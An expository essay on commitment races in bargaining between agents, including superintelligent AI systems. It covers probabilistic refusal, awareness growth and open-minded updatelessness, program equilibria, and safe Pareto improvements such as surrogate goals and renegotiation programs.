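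The responder must also distinguish agents from objects. If a boulder rolls towards Ann's car, she should always swerve, because a policy of refusing to give way can't deter a boulder. That gives other agents a reason to imitate boulders, or to send one. Companies do something similar when they assign complaints to staff who aren't authorised to offer refunds. Samin answers that Ann should ask why the boulder is there. She should swerve if it fell off a hill, but treat it as a threat if someone put it there to make her swerve. This distinction is sensible, but Ann can apply it only if she can find out how the boulder got there.

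### Two demands for 60

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, raises a more basic problem. Probabilistic refusal deters a proposer only if he expects the responder to follow it, and he may have committed earlier, when he expected her to follow a different policy.

Suppose Bob can bind himself to demand 60, and has to decide before he can verify Ann's policy. He thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that she accepts 40 without question, and a 5 per cent chance that she accepts with a probability just under 5/6. Committing to 60 is then worth about

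$$0.95 \times 60 + 0.05 \times 50 = 59.5,$$

so he commits. If Ann does use the probabilistic policy, it has come too late to influence him. She averages about 33, whereas she would have got 40 by simply accepting. Bob averages about 50, so he gains nothing from his commitment, but he can't take it back.

The outcome is worse if both agents can make demands. Suppose each can build a successor that will always insist on 60, and the other needs a month to verify that it has done so. If both lock in this demand, both get nothing. An agent that waits gets 40 if the other has locked in, and 50 if the other has also waited. Let s be the chance that the other locks in 60. Locking in is worth 60(1 − s) and waiting is worth 50 − 10s, so locking in is better if s is below 0.2.

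If both agents think s is 0.1, each expects 54 from locking in and 49 from waiting. Both lock in their demands, and a month later each discovers what the other has done. Probabilistic refusal can't help by then, because both have given up the ability to accept 40.

DiGiovanni explains such cases by distinguishing the best strategy in hindsight from the best strategy given what an agent believes when it chooses. The fight was wasteful in hindsight, and at least one agent must have misjudged the other, but both may still have reasoned well from what they believed beforehand.

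A defender of probabilistic refusal can reply that Bob's beliefs were unreasonable. If most capable agents used the policy, Bob should expect it, and so expect a demand for 60 to be unprofitable. DiGiovanni answers that this assumes what it needs to prove. Ann fixes her policy without seeing Bob's so that he can't exploit her. Bob may fix his demand for the same reason and expect her to adapt to it.

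A comment under Samin's essay describes this as a symmetry between a threatener and its target, since each wants to act independently of the other and have the other respond. The target may have an advantage, for example if potential targets cooperate against anyone who makes threats. The commenter doubts that such advantages are strong enough to make the problem unimportant, and adds that the threatener might have advantages too.

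Probabilistic refusal is still useful when it fails to deter. Against a lone demand for 60, Ann loses less than 7 points on average by using it instead of giving in, whereas she would lose 40 by refusing every time. Whether it deters the other agent depends on what that agent believed when it committed.

### Could superintelligent agents solve it easily?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) has no real need to hurry. It only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment and before its own deliberation becomes too long for others to simulate. According to the essay, an agent that can control what it looks at has plenty of time to think before either deadline.

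The essay then proposes a way to make mismatched demands less harmful. Two agents choose their shares of a pie without looking at each other's choice. If each commits to 49 per cent, both are satisfied and a little is left over. If each commits to 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49, and then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. The final share x for each agent satisfies

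$$x = 49 - 0.5(51 - x),$$

which gives x = 47. They lose 6 per cent of the pie between them, which is much better than a war.

The extra punishment is necessary. If the agents destroyed only the excess above 49, one of them could demand 70 in the hope of meeting an agent that demanded only 30, and lose nothing if the other demanded 51. With the extra punishment, an agent that demands 70 against 51 ends with 28, instead of the 47 it would have received by demanding 51.

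But the damage grows quickly with the size of the disagreement. Under the same rule, two agents that each demand 60 end with only 20 each. In general, when both make the same excessive demand, they together lose three times the overlap between their demands. According to the essay, superintelligent agents should predict each other well enough to keep the overlap small. Such accurate prediction is the difficult part, and the impossibility results for mutual prediction give some reason to doubt that agents can achieve it.

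A day later, the essay's author added a note expressing less confidence in the argument, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately while deciding what to commit to, and so expose itself to the other side's threats. The author still gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working.

Three days later, another note reports a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent refuses all excessive demands, except from anyone who committed to one *before* realising that the agent would make this exception. The exception seems harmless because it doesn't reward anyone who knew about it, and it avoids a fight with opponents who can no longer back down. But if many agents reason this way, those who commit in ignorance win, so agents race to commit again.

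A commenter replies that the agent should respond to the decision that produced a stubborn opponent, even if nobody can negotiate with that opponent any more. If yielding to stubborn opponents became common, more agents would make themselves stubborn, and others would learn to refuse them. This is plausible if the decisions influence one another, but a single commitment by an agent that never thought about the matter would still lead to a fight. The author ends with the more modest claim that the pie rule may stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster but doesn't remove the race.

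### Would early committers prevail?

Selection might settle whether agents commit early, even though reasoning can't. Early committers might prosper because they take the larger share from everyone who waits, but they might also die out because their commitments conflict with one another.

In the model with the Chicken payoffs, both happen, depending on how common early committers are. If drivers with higher payoffs become more common, the share of early committers settles at 1 in 19, as the share of reckless drivers did in the earlier population model. In such a population, an agent that estimates q from experience will be roughly right.

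But its estimate may be wrong elsewhere. Suppose Ann and Bob come from separate towns where each driver loses 50 in a crash instead of 10. Committing there is worthwhile only if q is below 1/99, so selection leaves about 1 per cent of drivers committing. Ann and Bob then move to a place where a crash loses each driver 10, and meet there. Each assumes that the other commits with a probability of 1 per cent, which is below the new threshold of 1/19, so both commit and crash. Their beliefs were accurate at home, but neither had experience of how drivers behave under the new payoffs.

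DiGiovanni makes a similar point about agents in general. No way of bargaining is best against every opponent, so selection can favour different ways in agents that have faced different opponents. Capable agents may therefore not converge on one, even if they accept the same decision theory. They may also become powerful enough to enter dangerous disputes before they are very good at resolving them.

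Selection may still favour moderation. More kinds of agents will accept fair demands than greedy ones, and DiGiovanni notes that evolution tends to produce a liking for symmetric ideas of fairness. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he objects to being confident that they always will, since agents with unusual values may think a fight is worth risking. For example, if Ann lost only 2 in a crash, she would gain by committing whenever q was below 1/3.

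Selection also favours fairness mainly when others can see it, because an agent prospers if its known habits lead others to treat it well. DiGiovanni doubts that selection strongly favours fair demands when the other side can't see them before making its own. An agent may therefore learn to be fair in thousands of small, visible transactions and still have reason to demand more in a single large one where each side commits without seeing the other's demand.

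A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay replies that agents don't need to reason alike to restrain themselves. They may know from experience, or from reading each other's code, that the other side will refuse a high demand. DiGiovanni accepts that this is possible, but says the same argument can also support a high demand. An agent that expects others to discover its commitment and adapt has a reason to commit. And if some agents have already committed to high demands, insisting on a fair split with everyone is also risky.

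## When a committed agent discovers a possibility it had missed

An agent that commits early may meet an opponent of a kind it never considered. Suppose Ann believes that every driver predicts her policy and gives way to anyone committed to daring. She commits to daring, and Bob drives straight at her anyway. Her beliefs ruled this out, so she can't use them to interpret it.

Ann would be better placed if she had considered reckless drivers, who dare whatever she does, even if she had thought them very rare. If her prior probability that Bob was reckless had been one in a million, seeing him dare would have convinced her that he was, because an accurate predictor would have yielded. Conditioning divides the prior probability that Bob is reckless and dares by the prior probability that he dares, which here is a millionth divided by a millionth, or 1. If Ann has never thought of reckless drivers,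 she has no prior probability that Bob is reckless, and her prior probability that he dares is zero. Conditioning only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already has, so Ann needs a new prior.

Philosophers call a discovery like Ann's *awareness growth*. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two kinds. In their example, someone deciding whether to see a film thinks it will be in French or German, and either a thriller or a comedy. If she realises it could be a drama, she *expands* her set of possibilities. If she realises the language could be easy or hard to follow, she *refines* the set, because "a French thriller" now splits into an easy one and a hard one. Ann's discovery of reckless drivers is an expansion.

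### Keeping the old ratios

One natural proposal is to disturb the old probabilities as little as possible. The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule of this kind in 2013 and called it *reverse Bayesianism*. When an agent becomes aware of something new, the ratios between the probabilities of its old possibilities should stay the same. If P gives the old probabilities and P⁺ the new ones, and A and B are old possibilities that exclude each other, then

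$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)}.$$

Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* uses the example of guessing the politics of your friend Jan. You think she is a liberal with probability 3/12, a centrist with probability 2/12 and a conservative with probability 7/12. Then you learn the concept of a leftist. If you give "Jan is a leftist" a probability of 1/4, the rule scales the other three down to 3/16, 2/16 and 7/16. But the rule doesn't determine the 1/4, and 1/100 or 9/10 would satisfy it equally well.

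This gap is serious for Ann because she initially considered only one type of driver. She has no ratios to preserve, so reverse Bayesianism lets her give reckless drivers any probability.

### When the ratios should change

The rule also fails when learning of a new possibility should change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you see your partner, who had told you she would be working late, enter your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely compared with a warm friendship. If you had thought an affair four times as likely as a friendship, reverse Bayesianism would require you to keep that ratio after you had thought of the party.

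Refinement can have the same effect. Once the filmgoer realises that the language could be easy or hard, she thinks that the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded and probably chose a film with easy language. She associates easy language with thrillers, so she raises the probability of a thriller relative to that of a comedy.

A defender of the rule could divide these cases into two steps. First you become aware of the party and keep your old ratios, and then you learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be odd, because nothing prompts the learning. A defender could also say that the filmgoer was only correcting sloppy reasoning, since she already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson agree that she had most of what she needed for the inference, but reply that she lacked the idea connecting the owner to the genre.

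Pettigrew retells a case from the philosopher Anna Mahtani that is harder to explain away. You are staying with a friend, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be your friend or the landlord, so "it's my friend", "it's a tenant" and "it's the landlord" each have a probability of 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there might be a second tenant. The rule requires the landlord to remain exactly as likely as your friend and as likely as a tenant, so the second tenant must have a probability of zero.

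Pettigrew's own counterexample is less convincing. In it, you know nothing about Jan and assign a probability of 1/3 each to Jan being liberal, centrist or conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and assign 1/4 to each of the four positions. You now consider Jan twice as likely to be liberal as conservative. This is reasonable only if every label deserves equal weight, and Gustafsson and Schwarz disagree about whether it does.

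Steele and Stefánsson accept that reverse Bayesianism may be defensible in restricted settings, such as a choice between mutually exclusive scientific theories, but they deny that it is a general requirement. When an agent conditions on evidence, one can separate the beliefs the evidence affects directly from those it leaves alone. But awareness growth can change how the old possibilities relate to one another, and then there is no clear way to make that separation.

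### How little the usual arguments require

Pettigrew asks whether the standard arguments for conditioning could supply a better rule. Several of them show that an agent does best, by its own prior, if it *plans* to condition on whatever evidence it receives. An agent can't deliberately make a similar plan for awareness growth, because as soon as Ann asks what she would do if she thought of reckless drivers, she has thought of them.

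One could instead treat the plan as a disposition, because people can be disposed to react to things they have never conceived of. But Ann still couldn't calculate its expected value, since her prior includes no probabilities for how her awareness will grow. So this argument doesn't constrain her new probabilities.

Other arguments require only that the agent's old prior be a weighted average of the probabilities it might end up with. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You may raise your probability for the right to 7/12 when you realise that the left has two branches, provided you would have raised your probability for the left to 7/12 if you had realised the same about the right. Both changes look arbitrary, but the requirement allows them because they average out.

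A third result is too strict because it requires the agent to keep its old probability for every proposition it had already considered. Ann was certain that Bob was an ordinary predictor, so she would have to stay certain and could never give reckless drivers a probability above zero.

Pettigrew concludes that awareness growth constrains our beliefs much less strictly than new evidence does. Two careful drivers who think of the same new type may therefore give it very different probabilities, and one may keep a commitment that the other drops.

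### Three ways to treat the discovery

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), ask what an updateless agent should do in Ann's position. As in the earlier game against a perfect predictor, the other driver moves first and foresees her whole policy. She commits to daring, sees him dare, and only then thinks of reckless drivers. Macé and colleagues admit that such drivers may be unlikely in this game. In bargaining, the agent could have missed an idea of fairness. For example, it might commit to punishing any demand above the Nash solution, and only then meet, for the first time, someone who uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

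They define three kinds of agent:

- A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its policy.
- An *open-minded* agent that is *ex ante optimal* works out the prior it should have had when it first committed, given everything it is now aware of. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those that fit what it has already done.
- An agent that is *open-minded unless exploitable* does the same, except where its willingness to revise would let an opponent profit from making it aware of something. In those cases it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before the discovery.

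The closed-minded agent never goes back on its plan, but the plan may stop making sense. If the agent discovers a rule that makes the planned action impossible, it has to improvise.

Suppose Ann decides that she should have given reckless drivers a probability of 1/2 from the start. By the earlier figures, always daring is then worth −5, and yielding to anyone who dares is worth −1. If she is open-minded and ex ante optimal, she yields. Macé and colleagues offer this probability only as an unrealistic illustration. They think it would be slightly more realistic for Ann to consider what kinds of evolutionary process shape the drivers she might meet.

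An open-minded agent of this kind is still updateless about what it observes. If Ann's revised prior for reckless drivers is 0.05, always daring has an expected value of −0.5, so she keeps daring even when she sees Bob coming. A predictor would have foreseen her policy and yielded, so Bob must be reckless, and she is about to crash. Open-mindedness prevents the crash only if her revised prior is above 1/10, whereas an updateful Ann would yield in either case.

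She must also not let seeing Bob influence her revised prior. If she decided that she should have expected a lot of reckless drivers all along, which would be natural with his car getting closer, she would be updating on what she saw and calling it a correction to her prior.

### Daring on purpose

An ordinary Bob can take advantage of the revision. If Ann's revised prior would be 1/2, he foresees that his daring will make her think of reckless drivers and yield. He therefore dares and gets 0 instead of −1, while she gets −1 instead of 0. If she had been closed-minded, he would have yielded, and she might never have thought of reckless drivers.

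| | Against an ordinary predictor | Against a reckless driver | Average if half are reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed-minded** | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| **Open-minded, ex ante optimal** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Open-minded unless exploitable** | 0 | −10 | −5 |

Two of the rows are the same because an opponent can profit from the discovery in this game. Suppose instead that Ann had never considered that a bridge could collapse, and she thinks of it as she approaches one. No opponent gains if she brakes, so she brakes if her policy is to be open-minded unless exploitable. If she is closed-minded, she drives on.

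Ann can't combine the best entries in the table, because her response to a driver who dares can't depend on his type. If she yields, ordinary predictors will dare, but if she dares, she will crash into the reckless ones. Whenever her revised prior is above 1/10, the policy that is best by that prior leaves her open to exploitation. So no method of choosing policies can guarantee both ex ante optimality and freedom from exploitation in every game.

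Macé and colleagues' example includes only policies that don't randomise. A randomised threat reduces the conflict. Suppose Ann's policy is to dare with probability 0.11 once she has thought of reckless drivers. As calculated earlier, an ordinary Bob yields if he foresees this, and she gets −1.99 on average against a reckless one. If half of all drivers are reckless, the policy is worth −0.995, which is slightly better than yielding, and Bob no longer exploits her. But if 60 per cent are reckless, it is worth −1.19, which is worse than yielding, so the conflict returns.

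### Whether the exploitation is acceptable

Macé and colleagues prefer ex ante optimality, even though it sometimes allows exploitation. If Ann accepts her revised prior and objects to policies that are worse by that prior, she has to accept any losses that come with the best policy. If she had known from the start that half of all drivers were reckless, she would also have yielded to anyone who dared, and ordinary predictors would have exploited her in the same way. To avoid that loss of 1, she would have to accept a loss of 9 against every reckless driver.

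This argument is good if the revised prior is right, but Ann's opponents can influence that prior. Kokotajlo objects that an agent can change another agent's prior by behaving in a way the other didn't expect. The second agent adds the strange behavior to its prior, perhaps with a high probability, and finds that the best policy would have been to give in. Agents that foresee this have reason to think of strange threats and commit to them early, so the race to commit starts again.

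If reckless drivers exist whatever Ann does, such tricks only make her aware of things she would have wanted to know before committing. That is less reassuring if her conduct affects how many reckless drivers there are. A reckless driver loses 10 when he meets a closed-minded Ann and nothing if she yields, so by yielding she removes part of what keeps such drivers rare.

### Learning which prior to use

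Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that agents also need to revise their priors for other reasons. In its first example, Omega, the predictor from counterfactual mugging, returns every week to ask for another $100, explaining each time that it is still using the same coin toss. An updateless agent keeps paying forever, because every week's deal is as good as the first according to its prior. By the hundredth week, many people would feel foolish for giving up so much money for the sake of a world that never existed.

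Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50 per cent chance to living among lizards who richly reward anyone with a policy of updating on everything. The agent is on Earth and can see that it is. If the lizards' reward is large enough, it still refuses to pay Omega, because paying would conflict with the policy the lizards reward. An updateful agent would disregard the lizards as soon as it saw Earth, but an updateless agent considers only their prior probability, whatever it observes. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior contains many hypotheses as odd as this one. Demski concludes that an updateless agent with such a prior will probably not learn.

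He describes a condition called *eventual learning*, under which the agent updates on each observation after a delay. Such an agent would pay Omega for some weeks and then stop. He doesn't claim that rationality requires eventual learning.

He also sketches a bargain between the agent's two possible selves, the one that pays and the one that would have won the prize. Suppose Omega will come five times, each self starts with $500, and the second receives $10,000 for each payment the first makes. If the bargain maximises the product of their final sums, the agent should pay twice. The paying self then keeps $300 and the other has $20,500, for a product of 6.15 million. A third payment lowers the product to 6.1 million, and five payments reduce it to zero because the paying self has nothing left.

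In an imagined dialogue, Demski raises the objection that an updateless agent passes up a gain only when it has a good reason, and that eventual learning makes it disregard that reason. He answers that a reason derived from the prior is only as good as the prior. He imagines an AI system that is supposed to use its designers' prior but has only narrowed the possibilities to two. One of them is wrong, and so bad that even an equal mixture of the two would lead to disaster. The designers would want the system to find out which is right and drop the other. An agent that is still working out which prior it accepts is in a similar situation.

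The example shows that an agent shouldn't always hold on to its first prior, but it doesn't show which revisions are safe. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argued that nobody can know in advance which ones are safe, since an opponent could punish an agent for revising its beliefs as easily as for reacting to a coin flip. Demski replied that an agent can accept Omega's deal sometimes and refuse it other times, and so get part of each benefit. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that the agent still has to choose one or the other each time.

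The objection in the dialogue also includes the claim that agents that update will want to make themselves more updateless. Demski answered in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would not modify themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results about when agents keep their properties over time, including some for several versions of updateless decision theory.

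### Discoveries made by thinking

Another of Kokotajlo's objections concerns what agents learn by reasoning. To reconstruct her prior, Ann has to set aside everything she has observed but keep everything she has come to understand. Because that understanding came gradually, she still has the old reason to commit before she has thought very much. At best, reconstructing the prior deals with the part of the race that comes from observations.

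Sometimes it isn't clear what the reconstructed prior should be. Suppose Ann first hears of a mathematical statement when she sees its proof. To be open-minded about it, she has to decide how probable she should have considered the statement before she knew it was true, and nobody has a satisfactory method for that. Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty aside. Open-mindedness doesn't solve this problem, but the problem doesn't count against open-mindedness in particular, because it arises for every theory that relies on a prior over logical facts.

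Steele and Stefánsson's cinema example suggests that awareness growth is also hard to distinguish from reasoning. They see the filmgoer's change of mind as awareness growth, while the critic they answer thinks she should already have drawn that conclusion. An open-minded agent has to classify such cases, because it revises its prior in response to new awareness but not new observations. When Ann sees Bob dare, she makes a new observation and also becomes aware of a new possibility.

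Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, thinks open-mindedness doesn't remove the basic trade-off between learning and being hard to manipulate. He sees open-mindedness as a way to pick the partial commitments that look best by our current knowledge. Macé and colleagues' result that no policy can guarantee both of their aims supports his view.

The trade-off may still favour keeping an open mind. *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, from the discussion of Soto's essay, argues that any agent's prior leaves out a great deal, especially about other complex agents. An agent can include the thought "I am probably missing something" in its prior, but the prior has to end somewhere, probably long before the agent knows enough to commit to anything forever. That thought might have made Ann less ready to commit, but it wouldn't tell her what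 to do once she had thought of reckless drivers.

### Choosing to close one's mind

An open-minded agent may foresee that its future discoveries will harm it, and bind itself to ignore them. Macé and colleagues think it would want to do this only for certain reasons. Reconsidering its policy may take too much computation, especially when Bob is fifty metres away. It may expect to acquire beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, like the agent in the earlier example that feared a worm in its brain. Others may also treat it better if it is closed-minded, for example because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

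The fear of acquiring bad beliefs is the hardest of these to judge. Someone who expects a skilled swindler to call can sensibly decide beforehand not to listen. But an agent with a poor prior will also reject many true beliefs, and refusing to listen would keep it from acquiring those too.

The Chicken payoffs allow a rough calculation of the advantage of being predictable. Suppose Ann knows that meeting other drivers may make her think of new types, though she can't say which. If an ordinary predictor has staged the discovery, she loses 1 by having an open mind, because she yields to someone who would otherwise have yielded to her. If the discovery is genuine, she loses 9 by having a closed mind, because she crashes when she could have yielded. She should therefore close her mind only if she expects more than nine staged discoveries for every genuine one, which is equivalent to the earlier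 threshold of 1/10.

Ann can't estimate this ratio by listing the discoveries she might make, because she would already have made any she could list. She could count how many of her past surprises turned out to be tricks, and after a thousand meetings with drivers, that count might be useful. The builders of an interstellar probe would have no such record for the inhabitants of another planet. If they made the probe closed-minded at launch and were wrong about the ratio, nothing it discovered on arrival would change its policy.

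## Commitments that leave room for later knowledge

The probe's builders could commit it to less than a complete policy. An agent can commit to a procedure for deciding its demands later, or to a way of limiting the damage if its demands clash with another agent's. Either commitment can backfire if it gives other agents a reason to demand more.

### Programs that read each other

A *conditional commitment* is one whose content depends on what others have committed to. In 1984, the economist R. Preston McAfee described a simple example, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma by comparing the other player's program with its own text. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects if they aren't.

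Suppose Ann submits this program, with the payoffs used earlier. If Bob submits an exact copy, both programs find a match and each player gets 3. If he submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1, by defecting too. So Bob's best reply is to submit the copy, and Ann's best reply to that copy is her original program. The two programs form a *program equilibrium*, a set of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different one.

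A program can follow the rule "cooperate if and only if you are committed to this same rule" without circularity by comparing its own text with the other program's. It never runs the other program, so it avoids the regress in which each simulates the other. The drawback is that the match must be exact. If Bob writes the same rule in another programming language, or adds a space, both programs defect.

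Each side must be able to read the other's program and check that it is the one that will act. With more elaborate programs, each side may also have to check how the other's program would have responded to a different opponent. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) assume that players can do all this. They suggest that their results may still be useful where commitments are cruder, such as climate bills that bind a country only if other countries' bills contain certain terms.

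However, reading code doesn't determine which agent gives way. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two AI assistants each pick one of three slots for a meeting between Ann and Bob. The first slot is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bob, the second is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Bob, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and Ann and Bob both get 0.

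Suppose Ann thinks that Bob's program, with probability c, chooses slot 1 against the program "always slot 1" and slot 2 against any other, and that otherwise it is "always slot 2". Submitting "always slot 1" is worth 3c to her and submitting "always slot 2" is worth 1, so she should submit "always slot 1" if c is above 1/3. If it is, and Bob thinks the same way about her, she submits "always slot 1", he submits "always slot 2", and they never meet. Each program can read the other perfectly, but by then it is too late for Ann or Bob to submit a different one.

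Ann's program could instead insist on slot 1 unless Bob's program is stubborn, but that would reward Bob for making his program stubborn. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, makes the same point about agents that each demand 60 per cent.

### A commitment that can come back

Another option is to delay when a commitment becomes binding. In the 2023 "boomerang" protocol, every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, during which the agent that made it can withdraw it. A system that everyone trusts, such as a blockchain or an international body, records when each commitment arrived.

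Suppose the period is one minute. Ann commits to daring, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. Ordinarily, they would crash. Under the protocol, each submits a sealed final decision before their own minute runs out. Bob's deadline comes after Ann's, so only his decision may depend on the other's. He can write "withdraw my commitment if Ann keeps hers".

If Ann keeps her commitment with probability x, this conditional decision is worth −x to Bob, and daring regardless is worth −10x. The conditional decision is therefore better for Bob unless he is certain that she will withdraw. Ann should keep her commitment if she is more than 90 per cent sure that Bob has chosen the conditional decision.

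The deadline creates a new race to reveal a final decision first. If Bob could prove before Ann's deadline that he would dare whatever she did, she would withdraw, and she would like to prove the same to him. The protocol tries to prevent this race by keeping decisions sealed until after the deadline and letting anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. If Ann showed Bob her decision early, he could cancel her commitment to daring.

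Bob might get around this rule by telling everyone that he has instructed a famously reliable agent to submit "dare regardless" for him, while the agent keeps the sealed message secret. Nobody could then cancel his commitment, but Ann might well believe him.

The protocol still rewards whoever commits first, so it makes the original race safer without ending it. It works only if agents can't easily make binding commitments elsewhere. Between distant parties, the tentative period would also have to be very long. A message takes ten years to reach a planet ten light years away, so a shorter period would end before the planet's inhabitants had heard of the commitment.

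### Making a clash less harmful

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea formally in 2022, for people who send representatives to play a game on their behalf and can't assign probabilities to how those representatives will play.

For example, two countries could tell their representatives to bargain over a territory exactly as before, but to hold a lottery if the talks fail. The lottery gives each country the same chance of winning the territory as a war would, and both avoid the fighting.

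Suppose agreement gives each of two agents 50 on average, conflict gives both of them 0, and the chance of conflict is 0.3. Each then expects 0.7 × 50 = 35. If they soften conflict so that it gives each of them 30, and their demands stay the same, each expects

$$0.7 \times 50 + 0.3 \times 30 = 44.$$

The two parties don't have to agree on what a fair division would be. This is an advantage over asking both to adopt the same bargaining solution, since disagreement about fairness may be the reason for their conflict.

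### Surrogate goals

Another way to soften conflict is to give a threatener something harmless to threaten. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) suggests that an agent add a "meaningless" goal, in the hope that threats will target it instead of the agent's original goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" the following year.

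Suppose Bob threatens to burn down Ann's warehouse, which is worth 100 to her, unless she pays him 20. Carrying out the threat would cost him 5, and she pays with probability 0.7. On average, she loses 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44, and he gains 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 5 = 12.5.

Now suppose that, before any threat arrives, Ann hands her affairs to an AI system that dislikes seeing a worthless pile of pallets burned as much as seeing the warehouse burned. It gives in to either threat with probability 0.7. Bob loses only 4 if he burns the pallets, so he expects 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 4 = 12.8 from threatening to burn them, and he switches to that threat. Ann still pays 14 on average, but she no longer loses the warehouse when her system refuses.

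The system has to respond to both threats in nearly the same way. If it gave in to threats against the pallets less than about 69 per cent of the time, Bob would go back to threatening the warehouse. If it gave in much more often, he would have reason to make more threats. If Ann can credibly commit to responding this way, she can get the same benefit without changing anyone's goals.

She also has to know something about Bob's costs. If burning the pallets cost him 6, threatening them would be worth only 12.2 to him, and he would still threaten the warehouse instead. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this kind of private information as a key obstacle, because the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

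### When softer conflict raises demands

Softening conflict also makes it less risky to bargain hard. In the example where agreement gives Ann and Bob 50 each, suppose Ann can push harder. Agreement then gives her 60 and Bob 40, but the chance of conflict rises to 0.45. If both push harder, agreement again gives them 50 each, but the chance of conflict is 0.8.

| | Chance of conflict | Expected if conflict gives 0 | Expected if conflict gives 30 |
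|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither pushes harder** | 0.3 | 35 each | 44 each |
| **Only Ann pushes harder** | 0.45 | Ann 33, Bob 22 | Ann 46.5, Bob 35.5 |
| **Both push harder** | 0.8 | 10 each | 34 each |

Pushing harder lowers Ann's expected payoff from 35 to 33 when conflict gives 0, but raises it from 44 to 46.5 when conflict gives 30. Bob has the same incentive, and if both push harder, each expects 34, which is less than the 35 they expected when conflict gave 0 and neither pushed harder. In general, if the chance of softened conflict is c, each expects 50 − 20c when both bargain equally hard, which is below 35 whenever c is above 0.75.

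In every row, softening the conflict benefits both of them, so it is still a safe Pareto improvement. The harm comes from the higher demands they choose because they expect it. Each therefore has a reason to accept the softening only if the other won't respond by demanding more.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two versions of this condition. In one, *participation independence*, Ann demands the same as she would have if Bob had refused to take part. Bob then can't weaken his bargaining position by taking part. For example, if Ann will push harder whether or not he takes part, his expected payoff is 35.5 if he does and 22 if he refuses.

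*Foreknowledge independence* requires Ann's demands to be the same as if she had known, before setting them, that Bob would refuse. Suppose she thinks, when setting them, that he will take part with probability t. Pushing harder gains her 2.5 if he takes part and loses her 2 if he doesn't, so she pushes harder if t is above 4/9. Her demand is then the same whether or not he takes part, which satisfies participation independence, but she would have demanded less if she had known he would refuse. If he does refuse, he expects 22 instead of 35, only because she had counted on softer conflict.

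That seems a good reason to want foreknowledge independence, but this condition is hard to verify because it depends on what Ann would have decided if she had believed something else. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats both definitions as provisional. It finds the argument for participation independence fairly simple, but is less sure how to state the argument for foreknowledge independence, the stronger condition.

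### Renegotiation

A *renegotiation program* is a way of softening conflict that keeps each side's demands fixed. Ann starts with a default program, the one she would otherwise have submitted, and adds a proposal for what to do if it clashes with Bob's. The combined program works as follows:

1. If Bob's program doesn't renegotiate, run Ann's default program against it.
2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
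3. If the result is wasteful and both sides propose the same improvement, carry out that improvement.
4. Otherwise, do what the default programs would have done.

If the defaults are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", and both players propose slot 3 as the replacement, they meet in slot 3 and each get 1 instead of 0, without either player lowering a demand.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that Ann never does worse by adding such a step, provided nobody punishes her for it. If Bob's program doesn't renegotiate, it responds to hers as it would have responded to her default, so the result is the same. If both renegotiate but their proposals differ, the programs fall back on their defaults, which also leaves the result unchanged. If the proposals match, she does at least as well as before. Since this holds whatever program Bob submits, Ann doesn't need to know how likely he is to take part.

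The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation matters because, without it, Ann's willingness to renegotiate could hurt her. Bob might refuse to renegotiate and demand more from anyone who is willing to. Ann could respond with a program that offers its fallback only to agents that don't do this, which would leave Bob little to gain. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that he might still do it if he bases his demands on a crude signal, such as whether the other program renegotiates at all.

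### Agreeing on the replacement

Players may also disagree about what should replace the conflict. Ann could propose slot 1 and Bob slot 2, which would bring back their original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by letting each program specify a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose one of the best outcomes in the overlap.

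Each player can then safely include a fallback that gives each player the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without harming the other. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so the fallback gives each player a payoff of 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about beliefs, players have no reason to object to programs that guarantee at least this much. They also prove that this kind of renegotiation can't guarantee noticeably more, even with many rounds.

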